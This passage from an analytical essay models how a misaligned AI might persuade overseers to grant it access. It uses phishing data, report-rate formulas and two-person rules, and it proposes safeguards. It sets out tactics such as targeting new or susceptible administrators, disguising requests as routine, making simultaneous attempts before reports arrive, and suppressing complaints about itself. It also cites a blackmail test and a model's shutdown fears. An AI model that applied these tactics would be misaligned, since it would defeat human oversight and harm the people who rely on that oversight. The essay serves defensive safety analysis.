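| Tóth and colleagues, unsafe actions | up to 10 | 5.1% | 41% | 35.5% |

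The formula always overestimates how many people are caught, but never by much. In the first workplace, eight emails caught as many people as 6.6 fully independent ones would have. Persistence therefore helps an attacker more than one might expect, since the people who ignored one fake email could easily have turned out to ignore them all.

This doesn't apply directly to the agent that asks 40 administrators for internet access every week, because the fake emails were disguised in different ways and Tóth and colleagues never sent anyone the same one twice. Repeated attempts on one administrator would work nearly as well as the formula implies only if the AI kept finding new requests that she didn't connect with the old ones.

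### Who falls for it again

The largest set of repeated tests comes from a research university that sent its employees 17 rounds of fake emails between 2016 and 2020. In *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 192,840 of these emails to 19,341 employees, about ten per person. Employees clicked on 12.47 percent of them. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for those who hadn't.

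The gap could arise because clicking once makes people more careless, or because some people were more careless to begin with. An earlier click in itself raises the chance of another by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. At the low end, stable differences between people would explain most of the repeat clicking. The effect was larger when the second email resembled the first, which suggests that people are vulnerable to particular kinds of message.

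An AI that remembered who had agreed to small exceptions could use that record to choose whom to ask next. Here that would have roughly doubled its success rate, since one in five people who had clicked on an email clicked on the next, compared with one in eleven of those who hadn't. The gain is far smaller than in the previous section's examples, where a few overseers were susceptible and the rest would never agree. At least for small slips, a workforce doesn't divide neatly into people who can be fooled and people who can't. At UC San Diego Health, hundreds of people resisted seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

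The choice of email made a much bigger difference. Click rates at UC San Diego Health ranged from 1.8 percent for a message about a suspended account to 30.8 percent for one about vacation policy, and those at the 20 European companies ranged from zero to 36 percent. A reader who follows a notice about vacation policy is doing something that staff do all the time. If the same holds for AI systems, an AI could raise its success rate far more by making a request look ordinary than by choosing a more gullible overseer.

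### Warnings and training

Warnings worked well in the one study that tested them, by Lain and colleagues. Employees clicked on about 10 percent of the emails without a warning and 3 to 4 percent of those with a short warning at the top that the email looked suspicious. A longer warning that listed the reasons worked no better.

However, the company put these warnings only on the fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real filter also flags harmless messages. If every request from an AI agent carried the same warning, it wouldn't help overseers decide which requests to refuse, and they might soon stop reading it.

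Training did much less. Half of Lain and colleagues' participants saw an educational page whenever they fell for an email, and this half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, against 2,155 by the other half. This may have been because the page falsely reassured them. In a follow-up survey, which only 151 people completed, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe.

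UC San Diego Health randomly assigned staff to different kinds of training or none. Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

Some results are more hopeful. In Hydari and colleagues' data, an earlier click had almost no effect on whether someone clicked again when the training page discussed the feelings or mental shortcuts involved and also urged people to report such emails. At the European companies, where staff who fell for an email had to complete a short course before going back to work, the failure rate fell from 8.5 percent in January to about 4.2 percent in the last quarter. But Tóth and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, and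 the emails changed from month to month. Since one email can be many times as effective as another, emails that were easier to spot could have produced the same improvement.

New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce at those companies during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. An AI looking for a willing overseer might likewise do best with someone who had just joined and didn't yet know which requests were normal.

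### How often and how fast people report

Someone who reports a suspicious email, rather than just ignoring it, may protect everybody and not only herself. The company in Lain and colleagues' study gave staff a button for reporting, and they used it on 9.4 percent of the fake emails, more than twice the share that led to a dangerous action. An attacker there was therefore more likely to be reported than to succeed. At the university, staff reported only 5.6 percent, less than half the share they clicked on.

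Reports also came quickly. On average, about a tenth arrived within five minutes of the email and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months, and those who were told they had been right reported more. They also reported real attacks, and in the last five months their reports would have exposed 252 large phishing campaigns soon after each began.

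These averages hide large differences between people. Office staff who used computers all day reported 22 percent of the fake emails, but shop staff who mostly used a single program reported under 8 percent. At the university, people who had reported one email reported the next 43 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for everyone else. An attacker who happened to avoid the habitual reporters might go unnoticed for a long time.

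Employees are also least likely to report a phishing email after they have fallen for it, when a report would matter most. Only 6 percent of Lain and colleagues' untrained employees who took a dangerous action reported the email straight afterwards. People who resist an email may also be less likely to report it when it is more convincing. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 working adults and asked what they would do. As the emails became more personal, those who didn't intend to click more often said they would delete the message rather than report it. These people were predicting their own behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a record of what staff did.

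Staff might report an AI agent less readily than a suspicious email. An email from a stranger is easy to see as an attack, but an odd request from an agent that has worked well for months looks more like a mistake, which staff would naturally refuse without reporting. But noticing odd requests is part of an overseer's job. The phishing figures therefore probably overstate how often overseers would report requests that look routine, and may understate how often they would report flagrant ones. How much reporting lowers the AI's odds depends on whether anyone acts on the reports.

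### Emails written by AI

The tests described so far used emails written for large groups. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared such generic emails with ones that an AI had tailored to each recipient. Its subjects were 7,741 university employees, who had all received a message about phishing training a week before the tests began.

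| Type of email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Tailored, written by AI | 10.0% |
| Tailored, written by a person | 24.2% |

The best persuader was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing. Only 99 people received the researcher's emails, so the true click rate could plausibly be about 17 to 34 percent, but that is still well above the AI's rate. The team used small AI systems that it ran on its own computers. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the trial, writes in its summary *AI Goes Phishing* that it expects higher rates from more powerful models.

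In an earlier and much smaller trial, the AI did match human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* that 54 percent of recipients clicked on tailored emails whether an AI or an expert had written them, compared with 12 percent for a control email. With only 101 participants in four groups, the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the AI and the experts.

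In Czybik and colleagues' study, the number of emails made up for a lack of skill. The human expert took almost 12 hours to write 100 emails and got 24 clicks. The AI wrote thousands at about three cents each and got 330 clicks from the 3,310 people it targeted, which is less than half the expert's click rate.

### From a click to a grant of access

Clicking on a phishing email takes a second and little thought, whereas an overseer who grants an AI access usually knows she is making a decision. People in the phishing tests also complied less often when an email asked for more. At the university, they clicked on 12.47 percent of all emails, but gave a password in response to only 2.99 percent of the emails that asked for one. Phishing rates therefore overestimate how often an overseer would knowingly grant a large request, but they may be about right for an engineer who approves thirty requests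 a week after reading two lines of each.

People who fall for phishing also usually mistake the sender for a colleague or the personnel department. An overseer normally knows that she is dealing with an AI, so phishing rates again overstate how often an AI would succeed. But the AI also has an advantage over the phisher, because an overseer has to answer its requests to do her work, while an employee can safely ignore a stranger's email.

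Overseers should be more alert than the average employee, too, because their employer can warn them that the system may try to mislead them, and many of them have technical jobs. This suggests a lower success rate than in the phishing tests, but those tests also suggest that a general warning may not help much. The staff in all these workplaces knew that fake emails might come. Czybik and colleagues' participants had heard about phishing only a week or so earlier, and one in ten still clicked on the AI's tailored emails. A warning seems to help most when it arrives with the suspicious message, and an overseer gets one then only if something has already flagged the request.

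The remaining differences make phishing rates too low as an estimate of how often an AI would succeed. In the university tests that tracked opens, staff opened only 35 percent of the emails, so the success rate among people who saw the message must have been higher than the rate per email. Unlike a phishing email, an AI can also answer questions, respond to doubts and spend months being useful first, though talking gives the overseer more chances to catch it in a mistake.

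When the overseer recognises that a request is large, the differences that lower the success rate probably outweigh those that raise it, perhaps by a great deal. If the true rate is a hundredth of Lain and colleagues' rate for dangerous actions, or about 0.04 percent, an AI that made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 34 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the true rate is a ten-thousandth of theirs, the chance is about 0.4 percent. We can't tell from the phishing data which of these is closer, because nobody in the tests had to decide whether to grant something they knew was dangerous.

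## Whether failures cost nothing and one success is enough

The last two premises of the many-attempts argument are that a failed attempt has no bad consequences for the AI and that one success is enough. Whether they are true depends on the organisation as well as the overseer. An overseer who refuses a strange request may report it to the security team, and one who agrees may not be able to give the AI much.

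### The race between success and report

The report rate, r, is the probability that someone notices a single attempt, reports it and gets the attempts stopped. If half of all overseers notice something wrong, a fifth of those report it, and half of the reports lead someone to stop the attempts, then r is 5 percent.

Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability p, a report ends the series with probability r, and otherwise nothing happens and the AI is back where it started. If x is the AI's chance of ever succeeding, then

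x = p + (1 − p − r)x, which gives x = p/(p + r)

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of being reported, and a report ends the series, the AI has about a 17 percent chance of ever succeeding, even with no limit on attempts. This is because a report is five times as likely as a success, and attempts that lead to neither only delay the outcome. The series lasts about 17 attempts on average. Without reports, the same AI would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 459 attempts.

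| Success rate per attempt | Chance of ever succeeding if r = 0.5% | If r = 5% | If r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 67% | 50% |
| 1% | 67% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Reports therefore weaken the central claim of the many-attempts argument, that an AI can make up for a lack of skill by trying more often. When p is well below r, cutting an AI's success rate to a tenth also cuts its chance of ever succeeding to about a tenth, and more attempts won't make up the difference. To have an even chance, it needs a success rate as high as the report rate. However, the skill it needs may be in avoiding suspicion, since halving r helps it exactly as much as doubling p.

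Staff at one logistics company reported 9.4 percent of fake emails and took a dangerous action on 4.14 percent. As a rough estimate, an attacker who emailed one person at a time there would have succeeded about 31 percent of the time if every report had ended the attack.

Computer security specialists have argued about this for years. In TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), Richard Bejtlich begins with the familiar complaint that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole organisation. He then describes an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding. Breaking into more systems leaves more signs to find, so a bigger incident is more likely to attract attention. For the same reason, an AI that approaches hundreds of overseers gives the company hundreds of chances to notice.

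Bejtlich adds that detection depends on how much the defenders can see, and that the security team often doesn't control this because other departments own the computers. The equivalent in an AI company would be conversations that only the overseer reads. The security team would learn of an attempt only if she mentioned it.

An AI that is stopped may also lose more than the rest of its attempts, because the developer might retrain it, replace it or restrict it more tightly. An AI that weighed these risks would begin only if p times the value of success exceeded r times the loss from being caught. At 1 percent and 5 percent, success would have to be worth more than five times what it stood to lose. This supports the commenter who told Gwern that an AI might decline such a gamble, but it is little reassurance about a system that expects to be shut down anyway. In the blackmail test, Claude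 had almost nothing left to lose, because the testers had told it that its servers would be wiped that afternoon.

### Reports that come too late or lead nowhere

The formula p/(p + r) assumes that the AI makes one attempt at a time and waits for the result, but an AI that can hold many conversations at once doesn't have to wait. If it approaches ten overseers at once, and repeats this until it succeeds or a report stops it, its chance of success rises only from 17 to 21 percent. With 50 at a time the chance is 41 percent, and with 100 it is 64 percent, about the same as for 100 attempts if nobody reported them.

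Simultaneous attempts therefore help a lot only when many people can grant the request. In the earlier example of a company with 40 administrators who can grant internet access, the AI would have a 15 percent chance of success if it asked each administrator once, one after another, and a 33 percent chance if it asked all 40 at once.

A burst like that would produce two reports on average, and in the phishing tests the first report usually came within minutes. The company might then withdraw any access an administrator had just granted. In that case, the AI would succeed only if it had already done what it needed the access for. It could copy a password file in seconds, but it couldn't finish a project that needs a week of internet access.

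A company can also receive a report and do nothing. If only half as many reports lead to action, r falls from 5 to 2.5 percent and the AI's chance rises from 17 to 29 percent. If only a tenth as many do, the chance is 67 percent.

*Powerful misaligned AIs* gives several reasons why warnings about a trusted AI might have little effect. An AI that decides what a busy official sees may summarise a complaint uncharitably or leave it out. An official who hears the complaint may weigh it as one argument against the many she has already accepted. Distrust also slows people down, so those who act on every warning may lose out to rivals who don't. The post compares this with the tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe.

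The comparison with tobacco isn't close, because tobacco executives had a great deal of money at stake, whereas a security team's job is to take reports seriously. But the point about filtering applies to ordinary companies too. If a company uses an AI system to sort its security reports, that system can play down complaints about itself. According to the post, a competing AI might expose the lie, but it may not be motivated to do so, or may never see the relevant evidence.

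A report may stop the AI only at the company that acts on it. If 100 companies use the same model and each has an independent 17 percent chance of losing the race, the AI is almost certain to succeed at one or more of them. With a success rate of 0.01 percent per attempt, its chance is only 0.2 percent at any single company, but still 18 percent at one or more of the hundred. If the first company to receive a report alerts the others, and they all act, the AI's overall chance falls closer to its chance at a single company. Success at one customer may also be worth far less to the AI than access at its own developer.

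### Attempts that nobody recognises

Overseers can't report an attempt they don't recognise. *Powerful misaligned AIs* argues that a very capable AI would give excellent advice nearly all the time, so it would be in people's interest to trust it. A false claim would come in the same helpful form as the true ones, rather than as the sales pitch people wrongly imagine.

In the post's main example, a politician ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state then paid $40 million for emergency repairs. She concludes that she should listen when the AI objects. It later tells her that her longtime adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff, a think tank report and letters from the public all seem to confirm this, but all of it traces back to the same AI. She has no more reason to doubt this claim than the other surprising things the AI has told her, most of which were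 true. To her, no attempt seems to have taken place, so r is close to zero.

This story is about a system much more capable than an ordinary persuader, but experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that part of it holds for existing systems. People who never learned the right answers kept following an AI adviser that was always wrong. They relied on it heavily from the start, and this changed only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. But they had only five conversations of up to five minutes each, about puzzles that people answer no better than chance, so an engineer who knows her own systems should be harder to mislead.

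A disguise also limits what the AI can ask for. If developers keep a system offline because they think it may be dangerous, it can't pass off a request for an internet connection as routine advice. It would have to ask for something smaller, or describe the connection as something else, which would work only if nobody checked.

### The price of staying unnoticed

Kalla's eight-week experiment is the best evidence on how much persuasiveness an AI loses by hiding its purpose. Covert arguments moved support for an economic policy by 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36.

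If an overseer responded in the same way, an AI's success rate might fall to a twentieth, from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, when it switched from open to covert requests. Its chance of ever succeeding would stay at 17 percent only if the report rate also fell to a twentieth, from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. If disguise removed the risk of a report, the AI would eventually succeed, but it would need nearly 1,400 attempts for a 50 percent chance of success, or almost four years at one attempt a day.

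These figures are only illustrative, because a shift in opinion isn't a success rate. The results also don't show how much of the gap came from the need for subtlety and how much from the covert chatbot having to wait for the subject to arise. Still, an AI can't assume it will keep most of its persuasive power when it has to hide what it is doing.

Kalla and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli cites one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections, which reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages. Overseers are easier to reach than voters, because reading an agent's requests is part of their job. But if an agent sent them a long argument for lifting its own restrictions, they could report it.

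A chatbot can argue openly for a position and still hide that its goal is to persuade. The one in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* argued openly for a policy on behalf of a campaign, with instructions not to reveal that goal, and moved people by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the messages as AI-written made no difference, presumably because 98 or 99 percent of participants already knew. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

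Those people also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. Overseers who learned that an agent had hidden its aims might likewise become harder to persuade and more willing to report it. If exposure halved p to 0.5 percent and doubled r to 10 percent, the AI's chance of ever succeeding would fall from 17 percent to about 5 percent.

By contrast, a second study, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), had an AI argue with people who believed in a conspiracy theory and found that telling them beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken its effect. Neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. Only 132 people received the advance warning, but that was enough for a reasonable chance of detecting an effect half as large.

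One warning told people only that the AI would try to change their minds, while the other revealed that it had been told to hide this, which is a better reason to distrust it. The AI in the conspiracy experiment also relied on strong evidence against theories that were mostly false, and its effect fell substantially only when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or arguments. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

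If discovering concealment is what puts people on guard, employers will have trouble preparing overseers in advance. A similar warning to the one they could give, that an AI may try to persuade overseers, had no detectable effect, and they can't say that a particular agent is hiding its aims until somebody has found out.

### What one convinced person can grant

In 2022, a chatbot convinced one of its testers that it was sentient. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for prejudice, for instance against particular religions. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he kept talking to it about religion out of personal interest, "and then one day it told me it had a soul". LaMDA also told him that it felt trapped and feared being turned off. Story's *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed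 to Be Sentient* (2022) adds that Lemoine said LaMDA wanted researchers to ask its consent before experimenting on it and to treat it as an employee.

Lemoine did a lot on LaMDA's behalf. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he transcribed nine conversations, submitted a case for LaMDA's sentience, and spoke to a member of Congress. He told reporters that a Google vice president had laughed at him. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that Lemoine said LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, so he invited one to his house to talk to it, and LaMDA chose to retain him. He also published a transcript and told his story to the Washington Post.

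None of this gave LaMDA more freedom. Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, which ended his access to the chatbot. The lawyer backed off, which Lemoine attributed to threats from large law firms. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* reports that Google dismissed Lemoine the following month. The company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said it would continue to develop its language models.

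In 1998, Billy Brown expected a confined AI to win over reporters and argue its case in court. Lemoine got LaMDA a lawyer and worldwide press coverage within weeks, but this didn't change LaMDA's situation because the people who controlled it disagreed with him.

The case partly supports the many-attempts argument. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had made a claim like Lemoine's. A chatbot far weaker than today's had convinced one person out of hundreds, which is the kind of rare success we would expect if the argument is right. But this probably wasn't an attempt in the sense used here. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell objected at the time that systems like LaMDA imitate how people express intentions and have none of their own. Lemoine, who calls himself a Christian mystic priest, had also steered the conversations towards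 religion.

The Lemoine case counts against the premise that one success is enough, but only when the person persuaded can't grant much themselves. There is no public sign that Lemoine could have given LaMDA more access, or that he tried to. He had also come to believe that LaMDA was a person with rights, which gave him a reason to seek as much publicity as possible. An administrator persuaded that a monitoring program is a nuisance has no reason to call a newspaper, because she can switch the program off herself. Vicky White had the authority to act on her own in this way at her jail, and the prisoner she helped had left the jail before anyone objected.

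Google's executives also disagreed with Lemoine as a matter of opinion, and they could change their minds. Mitchell predicted that if one person perceives consciousness in an AI today, more will tomorrow. If a future system convinced a tenth of a company's staff that it was conscious, some of those employees would probably hold senior positions.

### When an AI needs more than one success

Even an overseer with real authority may be able to grant only part of what the AI wants. The AI might need a password from one person, a network connection from another and an exemption from monitoring from a third. If a single report ends the series of attempts, the chance of getting k separate grants first is p/(p + r) raised to the power k. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of winning a grant (p) and a 5 percent chance of being reported (r), the AI has a 17 percent chance of getting one grant,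 2.8 percent of getting two and about 0.5 percent of getting three.

That calculation assumes that one grant doesn't help the AI get the next, but it might help a great deal. A password could let the AI read the messages of the people it has to persuade, and an exemption from monitoring would make everything it did afterwards less likely to be reported.

Writers on computer security disagree about how often one success is enough. TaoSecurity's post accepts that in most organisations an intruder who gets into one system can soon take over the rest. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, by an intrusion investigator, calls the idea that hackers need to succeed only once a misunderstanding of how attacks usually work. Both could be right about different organisations, since it depends on what the first success gives access to. An AI would need only one success if a single administrator's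 password unlocked everything.

### Requests that need two people

Some organisations use a two-person rule, which stops anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone, so that persuading one person isn't enough. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) require at least two authorised people to be present for any operation involving a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception. Each must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. An older instruction, *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), gives the rule's purpose, which is to prevent "a lone individual" from performing such a procedure.

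Some versions of the rule are physical. The crews who launch Minuteman missiles check their orders against a code in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. They must then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks similarly require one employee to enter a payment and a second to authorise it. These rules exist to stop dishonest or mistaken employees, but they work equally well when someone has talked an honest employee into a bad decision.

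The rule has a dramatic effect if the two people decide independently. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of persuading each of them. It then has a 0.01 percent chance of persuading both, and its chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts falls from 63 percent to 1 percent, even if nobody reports anything. The effect is much smaller if the second person tends to go along with the first:

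| How often the second person approves what the first has approved | Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (same as one approver) | 1% | 63% | 69 |
| Half the time | 0.5% | 39% | 139 |
| One time in ten | 0.1% | 10% | 693 |
| One time in a hundred (independent) | 0.01% | 1% | 6,932 |

A second approver who follows the first half the time only doubles the number of attempts the AI needs. Independence increases it a hundredfold.

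The two people's decisions are probably not fully independent. The second person usually sees that a colleague has already approved the request and may take this as evidence that it is fine, or may be busy and assume that the colleague checked the details. Some requests are also more convincing than others, whoever reads them. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8 percent of staff clicked on the least effective fake email and 30.8 percent on the most effective. If an attacker needed two people to fall for the same email, and they decided separately, the chance would be 0.03 percent with the first email and 9.5 percent with the second. The average of those two chances is 4.8 percent, but squaring the average click rate would give only 2.7 percent.

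A shared source of information is a more serious problem. The politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs* thought she had separate confirmation from her chief of staff and a think tank, but both were passing on what the AI had told them. Similarly, two approvers who read the same AI-written summary of a change may make the same mistake even if they never discuss the request. The Air Force's requirement that each person be able to detect an incorrect procedure would exclude an approver who understands a change only from the AI's description of it.

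The AI's chance of success also depends on who chooses the second approver. Suppose four of the 40 administrators would each grant a request 10 percent of the time and the other 36 never would. If any two signatures are enough and the AI knows whom to ask, it can send every request to two of those four. Each request then has a 1 percent chance of approval, and 100 independent attempts give the AI a 63 percent chance of at least one approval. If it can choose only the first approver and the company picks the second at random, the chance of at least one approval falls to about 7 percent.

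Most two-person rules also have exceptions. The older Air Force instruction sensibly lets people depart from the rule when an emergency poses an immediate threat to safety or security. But somebody has to decide that there is an emergency, and an AI might persuade that person of one that doesn't exist. A rule can also fail because nobody enforces it, as happened with the escort rule at Vicky White's jail. Software could have required a second signature regardless of her rank, but whoever could change the software would then be another person an AI could try to persuade.

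## What each view implies for safeguards

Requiring a second person's approval makes a weakly persuasive AI far less dangerous, but it does much less against a very persuasive one. A company therefore has to decide which kind of AI it is guarding against, or find safeguards that work against both.

### Limiting the persuader

If an AI would need superhuman persuasion to talk its way past overseers, a developer can decide in advance what level of persuasiveness is too dangerous, measure each new system, and limit people's contact with any system above that level. Most staff could then work as usual until a system crossed the threshold.

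Choosing the test is difficult. We can't infer how often a system could get an administrator to break a rule from its effect on opinions about housing policy. Some systems had already beaten expert humans in a text chat by mid-2026, so a developer that made this its threshold and applied it literally would now have to keep its best systems away from most of its own engineers.

Limits on contact can be partial, though. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its lead over expert debaters when it had to write short messages slowly. A company could make its AI agents submit large requests on a short form, with a fixed space for reasons, to someone who doesn't otherwise work with them. This would also prevent the months of friendly contact that helped prisoners win over staff. But the person reading the form would have less information for judging the request, a milder version of the problem Bostrom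 saw with restricting an AI to yes-or-no answers.

### Limiting the occasions

If an AI's success depends mainly on the number of attempts, a company should start by counting how many people can grant each kind of access on their own, and how often an AI can ask them. Reducing the number of administrators who can grant internet access from 40 to five removes most of the AI's chances to find a willing one. Each of those five will also see more of the requests, so they should get better at noticing odd ones.

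The company can also make refusals harder to get around. Unless somebody records the first refusal, an AI can take the same request to another administrator. Software could prevent anyone from approving a refused request until a person outside the team has reviewed it. The strictest version would bar the AI from making any further requests after a single refusal.

Reporting should take seconds, as it did for the logistics staff who had a button for it, and the company should tell people when their reports were right. Staff rarely report something they have already fallen for, so it might help to promise not to punish anyone for reporting a request they have granted. The company can also require a second person to approve large requests, preferably someone the AI can't choose.

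### An example with 200 attempts

Suppose an AI can make 200 independent attempts at a large request, one after another, each with a 1 percent chance of success. If nobody reports anything, it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The first two columns of figures below show how much various changes would help against this AI, with and without reporting. The last column is for an AI so persuasive that half of its attempts succeed.

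| Change | 1% success rate, no reports | 1% success rate, 5% report rate | 50% success rate, 5% report rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 17% | 91% |
| Half as many attempts | 63% | 17% | 91% |
| Half the success rate | 63% | 9% | 83% |
| Twice the report rate | 87% | 9% | 83% |
| A second, independent approval | 2% | 0.2% | 83% |

Against the weak persuader, having staff report 5 percent of attempts reduces the risk more than halving either the number of attempts or the success rate. With that reporting in place, halving the number of attempts allowed makes almost no difference, because a success or a report usually ends the series after about 17 attempts. To get the same benefit as doubling the report rate, the company would have to cut the limit from 200 attempts to about 13.

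The limit matters more if the AI can make many attempts at once, before anyone has time to act on a report. A company that rations requests should therefore focus more on how many an AI can have open at the same time than on the yearly total.

Requiring a second approval is by far the best single change against the weak persuader, provided the two people decide independently. The table slightly understates its value because the second person might also report the request.

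These changes do little against the strong persuader. If an AI succeeds half the time, even a rule that allowed it only one attempt would leave a 50 percent risk. Requiring ten independent approvers would reduce the risk to about 2 percent, but few companies could work that way.

Taking the decision away from anyone the AI can talk to would help. For example, the company could decide before switching the system on that nobody will connect it to the internet, and leave out the hardware needed to connect it. If someone must be able to approve the AI's requests, that person could avoid reading anything the AI writes and hear about the requests only from colleagues.

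The AI could still persuade a colleague to argue its case, but the colleague would then need to persuade the decision-maker with ordinary human skill, as Lemoine tried and failed to do for LaMDA at Google. If the AI wins over the colleague half the time, and the colleague wins over the decision-maker 1 percent of the time, each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success. If 5 percent of attempts are reported, the AI's chance of ever succeeding falls from 91 percent to 9 percent. This safeguard works only if the colleague makes the case in her own words. If she forwards a memo that the AI wrote, the decision-maker is exposed to the AI's own persuasion.

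### How developers treat persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks it would track, along with hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". A high rating for persuasion could therefore have held up a release, which is roughly the safeguard the skill view implies.

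OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, and investigations into misuse of its products. It also listed risks to research but not yet track, such as models that undermine safeguards. Persuasion isn't on that list either, although an AI that talked an overseer into switching off a monitor would be undermining a safeguard. Fortune reports that experts were divided on the revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

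OpenAI doesn't appear to have reversed this decision. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, shows that OpenAI was still applying the framework when it rated a model as critical for the first time because of the model's hacking ability. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework, but that announcement doesn't mention persuasion. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says OpenAI is also working on a framework for documenting the safety of training. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out OpenAI's safeguards in three stages: containing models during research, monitoring them when staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

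Some of these safeguards would also help against persuasion. In August, OpenAI described reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in place even when nobody needs them. It also redesigned its research systems so that breaking into one program wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI was worried about hacking, but an AI that persuaded someone to give it access to one program would face the same barriers. These barriers wouldn't stop an AI that persuaded an engineer with the authority to change the design.

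Google DeepMind added its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google DeepMind representative said the company was tracking models' ability to manipulate people and had developed new tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both efficacy (whether a model succeeds in manipulating people) and propensity (how often it tries). A company would need both figures to estimate the risk from many attempts.

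The April edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. That edition was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against the threshold and included testing by outsiders.

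In the April edition, Google also recommends stronger security than before for models above the threshold, to better protect them from theft and tampering by insiders and well-funded criminals. It doesn't recommend even stricter security, partly because it expects the harm from manipulation to develop fairly slowly and thinks society can defend itself. This reasoning makes sense for propaganda, but an administrator persuaded by an AI could switch off a monitoring program in a minute.

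Google is mainly concerned here with people who use its models to manipulate others on a large scale. Its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro concentrated on harmful outcomes such as economic loss, injury and damage to democracy. An overseer who grants an AI too much access may suffer none of these herself, and any harm would come later, from what the AI did with the access.

This focus leaves a gap in protecting overseers. Google requires safeguards on how people use a model above the manipulation threshold only when it releases the model to outsiders, not when its own employees work with it. Those employees include the overseers whose decisions matter most. The recommended security measures do apply inside the company and may include background checks, but these are meant to identify dishonest employees and would not detect an honest one who has been misled.

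Google has a separate set of rules for models that might act against their developers, and these do cover risky uses inside the company. They apply once a model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at getting around basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the possibility that it could seriously undermine human control. Possible responses include monitoring, audits and limits on what the model can do. An AI that talked its way past an overseer could fall under these rules, but the criteria for applying them don't mention persuasion, so testers might not look for it.

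xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) similarly assesses harmful manipulation together with hacking and weapons, and deals with loss of control separately.

A company's formal policy on persuasion may also be a poor guide to how its models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes tests of whether models would try to persuade people of controversial or harmful claims. In August 2025, several leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost always tried when the topic was a controversial opinion or a conspiracy theory. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models later improved, but Google's got worse, even though Google was the one that had added a manipulation threshold. This isn't a contradiction, because the tests measure a model's willingness to persuade and the threshold concerns its ability. But willingness also matters for overseers, because it affects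 how many attempts a model makes.

### What the safeguards cost

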